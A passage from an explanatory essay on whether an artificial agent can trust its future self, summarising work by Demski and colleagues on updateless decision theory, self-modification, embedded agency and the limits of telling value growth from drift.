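People rarely demand a proof before they trust their future selves, and perhaps an artificial agent shouldn't either. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where they count an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

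Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a plan for every situation in a single calculation, which no realistic agent could do. If an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour, any plan that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

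A more realistic version chooses one response at a time, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to choose red, it will choose red too. It might then have a reason to modify itself into an agent that plans everything at once.

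Demski and colleagues proved that this second kind of agent also has no strict preference for modifying itself, provided that it doesn't face such traps and meets several other conditions. Each modification must alter only one later response and must not force another modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the results as sketches and expect even improved versions to remain unrealistic.

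Part of the difficulty is that an agent belongs to the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it can model everything in detail and need not think about its own parts. A real agent's model has to fit inside the world, and the agent has to reason about itself as one more physical thing. It also needs time to work out what its own beliefs imply. Demski and colleagues hope to use a theory of such reasoning called logical induction, but under that theory an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for commitments.

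Even a complete solution would not distinguish growth from drift. An agent that accepted only successors certified to share its values would refuse Murder-Gandhi's pills, but the same rule would prevent a racist who held racial hierarchy as a terminal value from ever giving it up.

An agent that doesn't demand certainty might learn from experience which modifications are good, but Demski and colleagues expect this to have limits, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. If the woman tried an edit for a month before making it permanent, she might learn that she still rang her mother on Sundays, but not what she would do if her mother fell ill ten years later.
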